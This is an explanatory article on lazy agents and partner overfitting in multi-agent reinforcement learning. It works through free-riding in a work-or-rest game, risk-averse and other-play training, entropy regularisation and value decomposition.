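# Lazy agents and overfitting to a fixed partner in multi-agent reinforcement learning

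## What a lazy agent is, and what it means to overfit to a partner

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A lazy agent contributes little because its partner already earns the reward. An agent overfits to its partner when it does well with the partner it trained with but much worse with others who are just as competent. The two faults are easy to confuse because one agent can have both, but they have different causes and require different tests.

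### Learning beside another player

Kapoor (2018) gives the usual vocabulary in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Often the agent sees only part of the state, so its policy has to rely on what it has observed so far. The agent trains by trying actions, some of them at random (exploration), and shifting its policy towards the ones that led to more reward over time.

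The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts games with more than one player by how the players' rewards are related. In common-reward games, all players receive the same reward, as two cooks would if a restaurant paid both of them the same amount for every dish served. In zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards, so the players' interests can partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. A common reward is easier to work with in some ways, but it obscures each player's contribution. If the two cooks serve ten dishes, the total doesn't show how many each was responsible for. Researchers call working out each player's share the credit assignment problem.

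There are several ways to train a pair of agents. A centralised learner treats the two as a single agent, taking in both sets of observations and choosing both actions. Under independent learning, each agent runs its own algorithm and treats the other as part of the environment. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it. A developer can also take a trained agent, switch off its learning, and train a new agent with it.

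### Why a fixed partner drops out of the problem

A finished player with its learning switched off has a fixed policy, and from the new agent's side a fixed policy is no different from a law of nature. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this as a theorem. Write P for the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action a₁ and the partner takes action a₂, and π₂ for the partner's policy. As long as π₂ stays the same, the learner faces a world with its own transition rule:

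P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the partner's actions a₂.

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side because the sum averages over it. The reward is averaged in the same way. The learner therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the optimal policy is a best response, the policy that earns the learner the most reward against this particular partner.

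A learner trained with one fixed partner can do well with that partner and badly with another. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each steps to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they bump and earn nothing. If the partner steps left nine times in ten, the learner earns 0.9 on average by going left and 0.1 by going right, as if it were choosing between two slot machines, so training will settle on left. If that learner then meets a robot that steps right nine times in ten, its average falls to 0.1. Choosing a side by coin toss would earn 0.5 on average with either robot, but during training that would be 0.4 less per meeting than always going left.

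The corridor also shows that good habits can go unrewarded even when they don't lower the reward. Suppose the partner always steps left, and the learner can see which way it leans before moving. A learner that watches the partner and steps the same way earns 1, and so does a learner that steps left without looking. Only the learner that watches could get past an unfamiliar partner whichever way it steps, but the training reward doesn't separate the two because it doesn't depend on how the agent would do with other partners. Which one training produces is a matter of luck or of which is simpler to learn.

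A "fixed" partner follows a rule that never changes, but its behaviour can still vary. For example, it might remember what happened a moment ago and respond to it. Garrido-Merchán's result still holds for such a partner in a modified form, in which the partner's memory becomes part of the state, or a hidden part of the state if the learner cannot see it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) rely on the same reduction in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where they point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can compute a best response once the other players' policies are fixed. However, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players could become useless if those co-players change.

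### When the partner is learning too

The theorem does not hold while both players are learning. Each player's environment changes as the other improves, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. This might seem to solve the problem, since a learner whose partner keeps changing cannot rely on any one version of it.

Self-play sometimes helps. *MARSHAL* (2025) compares language models trained by self-play on simple board and card games with versions trained against fixed expert opponents, and reports that the fixed-opponent versions overfitted. However, the reported drop in performance was on games outside the training set, so it could reflect unfamiliar rules as well as unfamiliar opponents.

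But learning usually slows down, and a partner that has nearly stopped changing is close to a fixed one. Each player then approaches a best response to the other's current policy. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents, trained at the same time in a competitive game, that kept adapting to each other until each had a narrow policy fitted to its rival. Both did badly against opponents from outside their training. Some forms of self-play fix the partner deliberately. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines a version in which one agent freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Agents trained this way have a reputation for overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

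The two arrangements can have much the same result. With a frozen partner, only the learner adapts, and it picks up habits that suit the partner's fixed behavior. When both agents learn, they can settle on a convention that neither had at the start, which is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both follow it. In the corridor, two robots that learn together might both end up going left or both going right, depending on chance events early in training.

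Agents that train together don't always develop private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five separate self-play runs and found that they did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. This may be because lanes and junctions leave two drivers little to work out between themselves. Training together makes overfitting possible, but how much agents overfit varies with the task.

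### The lazy agent of 2017

The name "lazy agent" comes from a narrower problem in pairs of agents that share a single team reward. In the experiments in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), a centralised learner kept producing teams with one active agent and one "lazy" one, even though it received both agents' observations and so should have handled the pair well.

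In their explanation, one agent happens to learn something useful first. The other still has to explore, and its random attempts interfere with the first agent, which is already earning reward. This tends to lower the team's score, so training pushes the second agent toward doing nothing.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* illustrates the lazy agent with a two-player football team that earns reward for goals. One player has become the better scorer. The outcome is worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. Suppose the better player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to a teammate who could have shot, the team loses 0.2 goals in expectation. The reward reflects that loss accurately, but it doesn't account for what the weaker player could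 learn by shooting. With practice, that player might also have reached 30%, giving the team two scorers, but it gets no practice if it never shoots.

Sunehag and colleagues credit the football example to Matthew Hausknecht's doctoral work. In the slides for that thesis, *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht (2016) reports that a centralised controller for two simulated attackers used only one of them. He notes that a single attacker could do the job because there were no defenders, so the other's idleness is not obviously a mistake. The case for calling idleness a failure is much stronger when two active players would have scored more than one playing alone.

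In the football example, a lazy agent can arise without partial observability, although Sunehag and colleagues (2017) attribute the problem to it, and Kapoor repeats the claim. The weaker player would still learn to stop shooting if it could see the entire pitch, because its clumsy attempts lower the team's reward. Partial observability surely makes the problem worse, since an agent that cannot see its teammate will have more trouble telling which rewards it caused.

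Later papers use the term more broadly. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) applies it to any case in which some team members leave all the work to their teammates, whatever the cause. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) extends the term to teams of language models and treats it as a synonym for free-riding, in which one sub-agent contributes next to nothing and receives equal credit. This usage describes the outcome and no longer includes the original idea of an agent that is discouraged early in its learning.

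### Depending on one partner

The broader problem is overfitting to a partner. An agent that trains with only one partner can learn to exploit any regularity in that partner's behaviour, even which way it turns or where it puts things. This is the right thing to learn while the partner stays the same, but the agent can fail when paired with an equally good partner that has different habits. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that agents that always trained with the same partners overfitted to those partners' behaviour and could not cooperate with a new one.

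Researchers usually call this partner overfitting rather than laziness, by analogy with a statistical model that fits chance patterns in its training data. They also call it co-adaptation when both players have adjusted to each other. Lanctot and colleagues introduced joint policy correlation, a measure of how much reward agents lose when they are paired with partners from other training runs.

A lazy agent in the 2017 sense lowers its own team's score during training, so anyone who knows what two working players could have earned can detect the problem then. Partner overfitting doesn't lower the training score, which may be excellent and stay that way until someone changes the partner.

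Laziness and overfitting overlap when an agent comes to rely on its partner's willingness to do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures with new partners partly to free-riding, in which an agent enjoys the shared reward while its partner does most of the work to produce it. An agent that has learned to leave the steps that take effort to its partner will do badly with a partner who leaves them too. In the paper's games, each agent is penalized for its own effort, so it has a reason to hold back even once it is skilled. The weaker footballer faces no such penalty for shooting and holds back because its shots are bad for the team.

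### Three cooks who look alike

A kitchen example helps separate these cases. Two cooks make onion soup and share a reward for every bowl served. Between them, they have to carry onions to the pot, bring a bowl, fill it and take it to the counter. An observer timing them sees that one cook stands still for most of the shift.

A cook may be idle while her partner makes and serves all the soup, so that just as many bowls would go out if she left the kitchen. In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues formalize this idea by calling an agent fully lazy when its actions have no causal effect on the external part of the state, roughly the world apart from the agents themselves. They admit that the definition is incomplete. A cook who carries the same onion back and forth all day keeps changing the external state but contributes nothing. A cook can also help by stepping out of a narrow passage to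 let her partner through, even though she may change nothing outside herself at that moment.

A cook who stands still may also be waiting for a signal. Her partner always leaves the onions on the left-hand counter and walks clockwise round the pot, and she has learned to wait until he has passed. They serve a lot of soup together, and output would drop without her. But if she is given an equally good partner who walks the other way, the two block each other. Something similar happened in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game that researchers often use as a testbed. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) trained pairs of agents in a cramped kitchen with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. The agents earned about 18.5 with their own teammates and about 3.0 on average across ten unfamiliar ones. Returns also collapsed with scripted partners who could cook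 well, so bad partners probably don't explain the whole drop. Collisions went up too, as you would expect if each pair had learned a private convention about who walks where.

The remaining possibility is that nothing is wrong. She may wait for the soup and then serve it because her partner is quick with onions and she is quick with bowls. Sunehag and colleagues allow that some systems need specialised roles, and equal activity is a poor test of a good team. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) found such specialisation in *Overcooked*. It trained agents with memory alongside a variety of partners, and the partner tended to spend more time on whichever task it was faster at. An agent trained with one constant partner earned less reward.

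You can't tell from the stopwatch which kind of cook she is. If she is idle, sending her home for a shift won't change the number of bowls. To tell a sensible specialist from one whose habits work only with her current partner, the restaurant has to replace him with a competent cook who is slow with onions and quick with bowls. The sensible specialist will start carrying onions, while the other will keep standing by the pot with an empty bowl.

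## Theory: why doing little can be the best response to one partner

Partner overfitting starts with the quantity that a learner maximises. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average reward the learner earns with policy π₁ when its partner follows policy π₂. A learner that trains with one fixed partner, whose policy is π₂*, has to

choose π₁ to maximise J(π₁, π₂*).

A developer who wants an agent that copes with many partners needs something else. If D is a distribution over the partners the agent might meet, the agent should

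choose π₁ to maximise the average of J(π₁, π₂) over partners π₂ drawn from D.

As the corridor example showed, two policies can tie on the fixed-partner objective and still differ enormously on the average over partners. One reason is that some situations never come up in training. J(π₁, π₂*) is a sum over possible courses of play, each weighted by its probability. If a cook's partner never drops a bowl, every course of play with a bowl on the floor has weight zero, so the cook's policy for that situation has no effect on her score. A clumsier partner will put her in that situation. Extra exploration only partly helps, because it randomises the learner's actions but not the partner's.

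Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, draw a similar contrast for self-play, where training adjusts both policies. They note that in complicated games the self-play objective often has several maxima, so two agents that each do perfectly with their own training partner may do badly with each other.

### The work-or-rest game

Qu and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each choose to work or rest. Each receives the full team reward, which is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A player who works then loses 0.4 from their own payoff.

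| Learner's payoff, partner's payoff | Partner works | Partner rests |
|---|---|---|
| Learner works | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| Learner rests | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

A player who works gets a reward of 0.6 whatever the partner does. If the partner always works, a player who rests gets 1, so the best response is to do nothing. Unlike the weaker footballer, the idle player could do the job well, but rests because the partner is already doing it.

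Now let the partner work with probability q. Resting then pays q on average, so the learner should rest if q is above 0.6, work if q is below 0.6, and is indifferent at exactly 0.6. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, and this game has three:

- The learner works and the partner rests. Neither gains by switching: the worker would drop from 0.6 to 0, and the rester from 1 to 0.6.
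- The partner works and the learner rests, for the same reasons.
- Each works with probability 0.6, which leaves the other indifferent.

The even equilibrium is fragile when both players are learning. Suppose one of them drifts up to working 65% of the time. The other player's expected reward is now 0.65 for resting and 0.6 for working, so it works less, which gives the first a reason to work more. Under simple gradient learning, any gap between the two keeps growing until one player does all the work, and which one does so depends on chance.

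The lopsided outcome, where one player works and the other rests, gives the pair its best training score, 1.6 in total. The pair earns 1.2 when both work, since the second worker adds a cost and no reward, and 1.2 on average in the even equilibrium, where nobody works 16% of the time. But if many separately trained lopsided pairs are split up and the players matched at random, the average team reward falls from 1 to 0.75, because half the players are resters and two resters meet a quarter of the time.

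The training score can hide this, as in the corridor. If the learner sees the partner's action before choosing its own, "always rest" and "rest if the partner worked, otherwise work" both earn 1 with a partner who always works. With a partner who always rests, the first policy earns 0 and the second earns 0.6.

### Measuring the imbalance

Qu and colleagues define the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the two players' expected private costs:

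δ = | E[c(a₁)] − E[c(a₂)] |,

where c(a) is the cost of action a. In the lopsided equilibria δ is 0.4, and in the even one it is 0. The definition is easy to compute, but it compares costs and ignores contributions. Two players who both rest have a δ of 0. A sensible team in which one player has the more tiring job has a positive δ, although nobody is shirking.

Their analysis also includes an entropy term, a bonus for acting unpredictably. Reinforcement learning commonly includes one to keep an agent exploring. With entropy weight ε, a player facing a partner who works with probability q no longer jumps between working and resting at 0.6. It works with probability

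1 / (1 + exp(−(0.6 − q)/ε)).

At their setting of ε = 0.2, the game still has three equilibria. Solving the equations numerically gives two lopsided ones, in which one player works about 88% of the time and the other about 20%, and one in which both work about 56% of the time. The degree of free-riding in the two lopsided equilibria drops from 0.4 to about 0.28.

### Planning for a partner who lets you down

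The remedy that Qu and colleagues propose is strategic risk aversion: each player plans for a partner somewhat worse than the one it has. The idea comes from *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024), which introduced it mainly because it makes equilibria easier to compute and fits how people behave in economic experiments. Instead of its ordinary expected payoff U, player i maximises

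min over p of [ U(xᵢ, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, x₋ᵢ) ],

plus the entropy bonus. Here xᵢ is the player's own policy, x₋ᵢ is the partner's actual policy, and p is an imagined policy for the partner. The minimum picks the p that hurts the player most. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from the partner's actual behaviour, and it makes far-fetched departures expensive. When τ is close to 0, the imagined partner is the real one. As τ grows, the player comes closer to preparing for the worst partner possible.

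In the work-or-rest game the worst thing a partner can do is stop working, and how much this hurts depends on the player's own effort. The minimisation has an exact solution. If the partner works with probability q and the player with probability x, the odds that the imagined partner works are

q/(1 − q) × exp(−τ(1 − x)).

A player who always works (x = 1) loses nothing if the partner stops, so the imagined partner is the same as the real one. A player who always rests (x = 0) depends entirely on the partner's work. If the real partner works 90% of the time, the resting player's imagined partner works 77% of the time at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 2. Since 55% is below the break-even point of 60%, the resting player can improve its risk-averse score at τ = 2 by doing some of the work.

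If the partner never rests, the KL divergence is infinite for any imagined partner who does, so the minimum cannot include one. Without the entropy bonus, a player who rests while its partner always works would therefore keep resting at any level of risk aversion. The bonus makes each player take every action at least occasionally, so the minimum can include a partner who rests more often.

### The theorem and its limits

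Qu and colleagues prove that if τ > C/δ², the game has no equilibrium with a degree of free-riding above δ. The result covers two-player symmetric games with finitely many actions, in which both players share a reward and pay the same private cost for the same action. The constant is

C = 2(ε log n + v)(c_max − c_min)²/ε²,

where n is the number of actions, c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest costs, and v bounds the spread of payoffs.

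The proof shows that very risk-averse players end up solving the same problem. Entropy keeps each action's probability above some minimum in equilibrium, so KL cannot exceed a fixed number K. The penalty for imagining even the worst partner is then at most K/τ, which shrinks as τ grows. Each player's score is therefore within K/τ of its score against the worst possible partner, which doesn't depend on the real partner. In a symmetric game, this worst-case score is the same function for both players, and entropy gives it a single maximum. Both policies must be close to that maximum, so they are close to each other and their costs are nearly equal.

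The bound is very loose. For the work-or-rest game with ε = 0.2, C is about 12.3, so the theorem guarantees that there is no free-riding above 0.1 only if τ is more than 1,200. Ruling out the maximum of 0.4 requires a τ of about 77. When the game is solved numerically, the lopsided equilibria merge with the even one at a τ of about 0.83. Qu and colleagues describe a merger of this kind, and they set τ to 10 in their kitchen experiments. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but isn't useful for choosing τ.

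The paper also calls this result a "free-lunch" theorem, which seems too favorable a description for this game. With ε = 0.2 and extreme risk aversion, both players work about 95% of the time. Compared with the lopsided equilibrium, the average team reward rises from 0.91 to nearly 1, but the players' combined payoff, after subtracting effort, falls from about 1.38 to 1.23 because both usually work when one would be enough. The extra work protects each player against a partner who rests, which may well justify the lower payoff, but only if partners do change.

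Risk aversion has less of a downside when the agents' efforts add up. In another example from the same paper, two robots push an object towards a target at distance ā. Both lose reward when their total force differs from ā, and each also loses reward for the force it uses. Without risk aversion, each robot pushes with force ā/3 on average, so together they supply only two-thirds of the force needed. With risk aversion, the average force rises to ā/(3 − τε/2), because each robot allows for the possibility that the other will push less. The pair's total reward, including the penalties for effort, is highest when each pushes with force 0.4ā, which corresponds to τε = 1. Beyond that point, the shared reward continues to improve, but the effort penalties grow by more.

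### When caution means doing less

The proof shows that both players make nearly the same effort, but that effort could be close to zero. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each hunter earns 4 if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who chooses the hare always earns 2, and one who hunts the stag alone earns nothing.

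The theorem covers this game because the payoffs above equal a shared reward of 6 if both players hunt the stag and 2 otherwise, minus an individual penalty of 2 for hunting the stag. Strong risk aversion then removes free-riding by making both players hunt hares. Gonzales and colleagues observed this in a grid version of the game. Their more risk-averse agents settled on hares, with team returns near 20, while the less risk-averse ones learned to hunt stags and reached about 60. The hare hunters were also the least affected when a partner began acting erratically, because they didn't need a partner to catch hares.

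*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) derives the same tendency with a different measure of risk. A risk-neutral player hunts the stag only if it believes the probability that its partner will do so exceeds a threshold, which is one half for the payoffs above. The paper shows that any aversion to variable returns raises this threshold, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

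A risk-averse player favours the action whose payoff doesn't depend on its partner. In the work-or-rest game that action is working, and in the stag hunt it is hunting the hare. Risk aversion therefore counters free-riding when one player can do the job alone, but it can stop both players from trying when the job takes two.

### SRPO: training with an imagined partner

In a large game, nobody can compute the worst plausible partner exactly, so Qu and colleagues train one. Their algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The usual version for agents that learn independently is called independent PPO.

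SRPO gives every agent a fictitious adversary, a second policy that stands in for its partner. In each round, the agent plays with its adversary and records what happened. The agent then updates its policy to earn more reward, with the usual entropy bonus. The adversary updates its policy to make the agent earn less, with a penalty of 1/τ times the KL divergence between its own policy and the real partner's current policy. The cycle repeats with the next agent.

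In a two-player game, then, the agent collects its experience with the adversary, and the real partner influences training only through the penalty. Without the penalty, the adversary could learn to keep standing in a doorway, and the agent would learn to cope with sabotage that no real teammate commits. Qu and colleagues note that unconstrained adversarial training is often unstable and produces overcautious policies. With the penalty, the adversary behaves like the real partner performing badly, for example by leaving an onion where it is. As the real partner learns, the range of plausible bad behavior changes too.

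SRPO takes roughly twice as long to train as independent PPO for the same amount of play, although agents with interchangeable roles can share one policy and one adversary. SRPO agents did better with unfamiliar partners than independent PPO agents in the kitchen, tag, warehouse and debate tasks covered in later sections.

Qu and colleagues prove only that a simplified gradient version of SRPO converges to the risk-averse equilibrium in two-player games where each player moves once, provided that entropy and risk aversion satisfy an inequality. In the work-or-rest game, that inequality requires an entropy weight above 2, more than ten times the 0.2 in their example. Because the proof doesn't cover larger problems, the case for SRPO there has to rest on experiments.

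### Overfitting when nobody pays for effort

If every action costs the same, δ is always 0 and the free-riding theorem has no content, but agents can still overfit to each other. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn a reward if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

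Agents that learn together soon agree on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and they earn 1 every time. Which lever they agree on depends on chance during training, so two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever would have been a safe choice for them because it is the only one that stands out from the rest. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because a pair that trains together can earn more by agreeing on any of the other nine. Both players are active throughout, and neither has anything to gain from the other's effort.

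Risk aversion seems unlikely to help here. If the partner deviates to another lever, the player gets nothing, whichever of the ten it pulled, so preparing for deviations gives it no reason to choose the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues change the objective instead. Their method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for the agent's training partner, so an agent that favours lever 3 might meet a partner that favours lever 7. This is the averaged objective from the start of the section, with D made up of relabelled copies of one partner. In their experiment, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners from other runs, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate across runs.

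Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds that the argument for its optimality assumes that the objective has only one best policy. If there are several, separately trained agents can again choose different ones. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents designed to do without specialised conventions also fail to coordinate with partners that use them. For example, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a team that long ago settled on lever 3.

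### Is more randomness enough?

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) propose a much simpler remedy, increasing the entropy bonus that standard algorithms already have. Dec-POMDPs are games in which all players share one reward and each may see only part of the situation.

A game with three actions illustrates the idea. The players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on "both first" or "both second". In a large population split evenly between those conventions, random pairs average 0, whereas players who always chose the third action would earn 1. With an entropy weight of 1.0, training still led to one of the two conventions. With a weight of 1.2, agents in every run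 favoured the third action, and agents from different runs were fully compatible.

The entropy bonus has a single peak, at complete randomness, so giving it a large enough weight removes the separate maxima that self-play could have reached. Forkel and colleagues prove that for every Dec-POMDP there is a finite weight above which training converges to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The proof assumes that every action in every situation has its own parameter and that training follows the exact gradient continuously. The researchers withdrew a further claim about noisy training in discrete steps after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still believe the claim is true.

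A policy trained this way may be close to random, so after training it always takes its most probable action. The entropy weight is one setting of a standard algorithm, but changing it had a large effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With a weight of 0.01, pairs scored 24.51 out of 25 when the two players had trained together and 15.45 when they came from different runs. Raising the weight to 0.05 brought those scores to 24.48 and 24.45. With five players and a weight of 0.01, the score fell from 24.09 to 0.32 when players came from different runs. A weight of 0.08 raised that 0.32 to at least 21.

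Heavy randomness is harmful when a good plan depends on a reliable partner. In another of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send an arbitrary signal without losing points, lose points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. When showing the animal deducts 3 points, high-entropy training finds the best plan that needs no prior agreement, which is to show it and earn 7. When showing deducts 8, the same plan would still earn 2, but Alice learns to quit because Bob guesses too randomly during training for showing him the animal to be worth 8 points. In Yokai, another cooperative game they tested, scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners became equal only when the entropy weight was so high that the agents could barely learn.

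Qu and colleagues reply that entropy does not eliminate free-riding. The theorem of Forkel and colleagues assumes a common reward, so it doesn't cover games that also penalize agents individually. When Qu and colleagues varied the entropy weight in experiments on their kitchen and tag tasks, entropy alone failed to produce agents that coped with new partners. Forkel and colleagues had found that higher entropy did help in *Overcooked*. The kitchen task of Qu and colleagues penalizes each agent for its own movements and collisions, which could explain some of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Gonzales and colleagues used a version of *Overcooked* with a team reward, and their entropy-only agent did about as badly with unfamiliar partners as agents trained to find ordinary equilibria, though they tested it with a different learning algorithm.

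The reply is too strong as a general claim. In the work-or-rest game, an entropy weight of 0.25 or more removes the lopsided equilibria without any risk aversion. Each player then works about 55% of the time, so if both afterwards switch to their most probable action, both always work. But this result depends on the cost of working. If the cost rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the same procedure has each player working about 45% of the time. The most probable action is then resting, so both players rest and the team earns nothing, although a single worker would still bring in more than the work costs. Strongly risk-averse players would mostly work at either cost, because working yields a net gain even if the partner rests. High entropy can make two players behave alike, but in a game with private costs it doesn't ensure that either of them works.

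## Measuring how much each agent contributes

The degree of free-riding compares what two players spend on effort and leaves out what each of them brings in. To find that out, researchers have to compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had behaved differently. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average reward that two agents share, and let b be some baseline behaviour, such as standing still or acting at random. The first agent's contribution is then

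J(π₁, π₂) − J(b, π₂).

We can measure an agent's contribution by removing it and seeing how the team performs without it. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) similarly tests trained teams by randomising one agent's actions at various moments and recording how much the final reward changes. A second program learns when to randomise. If it can often randomise an agent's actions without changing the team's reward, that agent counts as unimportant.

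The comparison is misleading when agents duplicate each other. If both players in the work-or-rest game always work, scrambling either one leaves the team reward at 1. Each appears to contribute nothing, although the team would earn nothing if neither worked.

### Splitting the team's value

Agents that learn from a shared reward face the same problem during training, but with less information. An agent wandering through an empty part of a maze may receive a reward because its teammate, out of sight, has just delivered something. The learning algorithm then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it was doing. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious, and designed value decomposition to deal with them and with lazy agents.

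The method works with action values. Q(h, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a after a history of observations h. A centralised learner needs a value for every pair of actions, which makes 64 pairs if each agent has eight actions. Value decomposition assumes instead that the team's value is roughly a sum:

Q(h¹, h², a¹, a²) ≈ Q̃₁(h¹, a¹) + Q̃₂(h², a²).

In the basic version, each agent's network takes in only that agent's observations and outputs a value for each of its actions. The training program adds up the values of the two actions taken. It compares this total with the team reward that followed plus the best total available at the next step, slightly discounted, and adjusts both networks to shrink the gap. Neither network receives its own reward. Credit is split between them because the observations of an agent carrying an item towards the drop-off point predict the coming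 reward, and its teammate's usually don't. After training, each agent picks the action its own network values most. These choices also maximise the sum, so the agents can act without a central controller.

When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the learned values for one pair, an agent's value spiked just before it dropped off an item. These values are only a loose record of each agent's contribution, because training doesn't determine their overall level. Adding 5 to every value in one agent's network and subtracting 5 from every value in the other's would leave the total and both agents' choices unchanged, so a low value isn't evidence that an agent is lazy.

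### Switch, Fetch and Checkers

The experiments used three grid-world tasks for two agents that could see only a few squares around them.

- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and each scores a point for reaching a goal at the other end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out.
- In Fetch, they collect an item from the far side of the map and carry it home. The team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a drop-off, after which the item is available again.
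- In Checkers, one agent earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses it 10 for a lemon. For the other agent, the stakes are 1 and −1. A wall of lemons blocks the way to the apples, so the second agent should eat a path through it and leave the apples to the first.

Sunehag and colleagues compared nine architectures on seven tasks. The tasks were Checkers and three versions each of Switch and Fetch (an open map, one corridor and two corridors). The architectures were independent learners, two kinds of centralised agent, and six kinds of separate agents with value decomposition, some of which also had shared weights, role labels or communication channels. Each architecture trained ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes per run, which made 630 runs.

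Separate agents with value decomposition did much better than independent learners and centralised agents, regardless of which other techniques they used. A centralised agent with value decomposition came in between.

Value decomposition alone did not always prevent laziness, however. On the open Fetch map, two agents that take turns can deliver about twice as often as one, because one is already at the pick-up point when the other returns to the drop-off point. On the map with a single corridor, the agents have to get past each other, and training with plain value decomposition still produced a lazy agent. This is probably because an agent that moves clumsily in the corridor blocks its partner, so keeping out of the way is a quick improvement, as it was for the weaker footballer. The decomposition can correctly attribute the team's lost points to that agent's moves, but this only encourages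 the agent to stop moving.

### Giving both agents the same network

Weight sharing, in which both agents run the same network, did help in the corridor. Anything the better agent learns is immediately available to the other, so neither can stay behind. Sunehag and colleagues call the resulting property agent invariance, meaning that if two agents swapped their histories, they would also swap their behaviour.

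Identical agents that share one network have trouble when a task calls for different roles. For example, two robots that follow the same rule at a doorway may both wait or both go. Giving each agent a label with its identity lets the shared network behave differently for each. Agents with shared weights and labels learned the one-corridor Fetch task perfectly, and did better on Switch than agents with shared weights alone.

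In Checkers, sharing weights between the agents caused trouble because the points at stake are ten times larger for one agent than for the other, and a single network has to produce values on both scales.

One-corridor Fetch is good evidence that an idle agent can hurt the team, because a different training method raised the team's score on the same map. There was no such comparison for Hausknecht's pair of attackers, where one could score unaided. The Fetch scores are for whole teams, though, so they don't show how evenly the agents with shared weights divided the work. Weight sharing also doesn't solve partner overfitting, because each agent still trains with a copy of itself, and the copies can settle on a convention that a pair from another run wouldn't have learned.

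### Laziness as a lack of effect

Value decomposition relies on the team's rewards, but in many tasks the team receives none until it wins or loses. Liu and colleagues argue that lazy agents make such tasks especially hard to learn. Their method, LAIES, gives agents interim rewards for affecting the environment.

The researchers train a model, f, to predict the next external state (the world apart from the agents) from the current state s, the history h and everyone's actions. To find the effect of agent j's action, the program predicts what will follow from it, predicts what would have followed from each of the agent's other available actions, and compares:

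effect of aⱼ = ‖ f(s, h, aⱼ, a₋ⱼ) − average over a′ ≠ aⱼ of f(s, h, a′, a₋ⱼ) ‖².

Here a₋ⱼ denotes the teammates' actions, which stay fixed. This effect is zero for a fully lazy agent, and a team is fully lazy if its joint action has no effect.

Suppose an agent next to a box has five actions, one of which moves the box by a square. If the agent pushes, the box moves 1 and would otherwise have moved 0, so the effect is 1. If it stands still, the box moves 0 and would have moved 1/4 on average under the other four actions, so the effect is 1/16. Pushing earns a much larger reward, but the idle agent still earns a little because it could have moved the box, so an agent that always stands beside a box isn't fully lazy by this measure.

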